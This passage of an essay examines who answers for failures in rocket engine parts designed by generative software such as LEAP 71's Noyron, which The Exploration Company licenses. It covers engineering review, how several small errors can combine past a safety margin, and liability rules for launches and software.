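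A company could give the engineers who will sign for a design time to experiment with it. They might predict what happens when a cooling channel becomes narrower, then run the simulation to check. This would slow the project slightly but show the engineers where their understanding is poor before they have to approve the design.

### Who answers for a failure

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when one company writes the generator and another flies the engine. The Exploration Company's *TEC partners with LEAP71 to speed up next-generation rocket engine design* (2026) announces that the company took a five-year, renewable licence for the rocket version of LEAP71's Noyron in March 2026. It will use the software to generate the shapes of engine components and validate the designs through its "standard analysis and test approach".

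By the logic of the aviation rule, Noyron would not need qualification here, because the licensee verifies its output. The licensee also decides when the evidence is good enough to fly the part, so it carries most of the responsibility for that decision. The announcement doesn't specify who would pay if a generated part failed, and the contract isn't public.

If the wall of an engine burns through in flight and a customer loses a satellite, the cause might be a wrong heat-transfer formula, which LEAP 71 wrote, a wrong coolant temperature, which an engineer at The Exploration Company entered, or cooling channels that the printing company made too narrow. Investigators could tell these apart only if someone had kept the software version, the inputs, the scans of the part and the data from its firings. Even with those records, they may find that several causes combined. The cooling calculation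 for the 20 kN engine had a margin of 7%. A formula that is 5% too optimistic and a print that cools 5% less well would each be harmless alone, but together they would exceed the margin.

Whoever made the mistake doesn't necessarily pay for the damage. For launches under a US licence, the companies involved generally have to waive claims against each other, so each bears its own losses. If debris causes damage on the ground in another country, the launching state must pay under the 1972 Liability Convention, regardless of fault. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, count software as a product. An injured person might therefore be able to claim against the maker of the software that generated the design, but the rules don't cover damage to property used only for business, such as a commercial satellite.

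Yu and colleagues argue that the engineer who submits a design should remain accountable for it, and that the AI should count as a collaborator, not a legal author. This fits aviation practice, where the applicant must certify compliance, and it gives at least one person a strong reason to object. Holding that person accountable is fair only if they have the time to review the design, the authority to refuse it and access to the reasoning behind it. Tan notes that a record that a human accepted the work doesn't show that the work is correct.

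A company that licenses a generator will probably have trouble checking its rules. Engineers at The Exploration Company can test a wall that Noyron made 2 mm thick, but they may not be able to read the rule that set the thickness. If they can't, only LEAP 71 can check the rule, and LEAP 71 should share the responsibility when it is wrong. The licence could require LEAP 71 to disclose the range over which each rule has been tested, and to tell customers when it finds a mistake in a rule that their engines already use.
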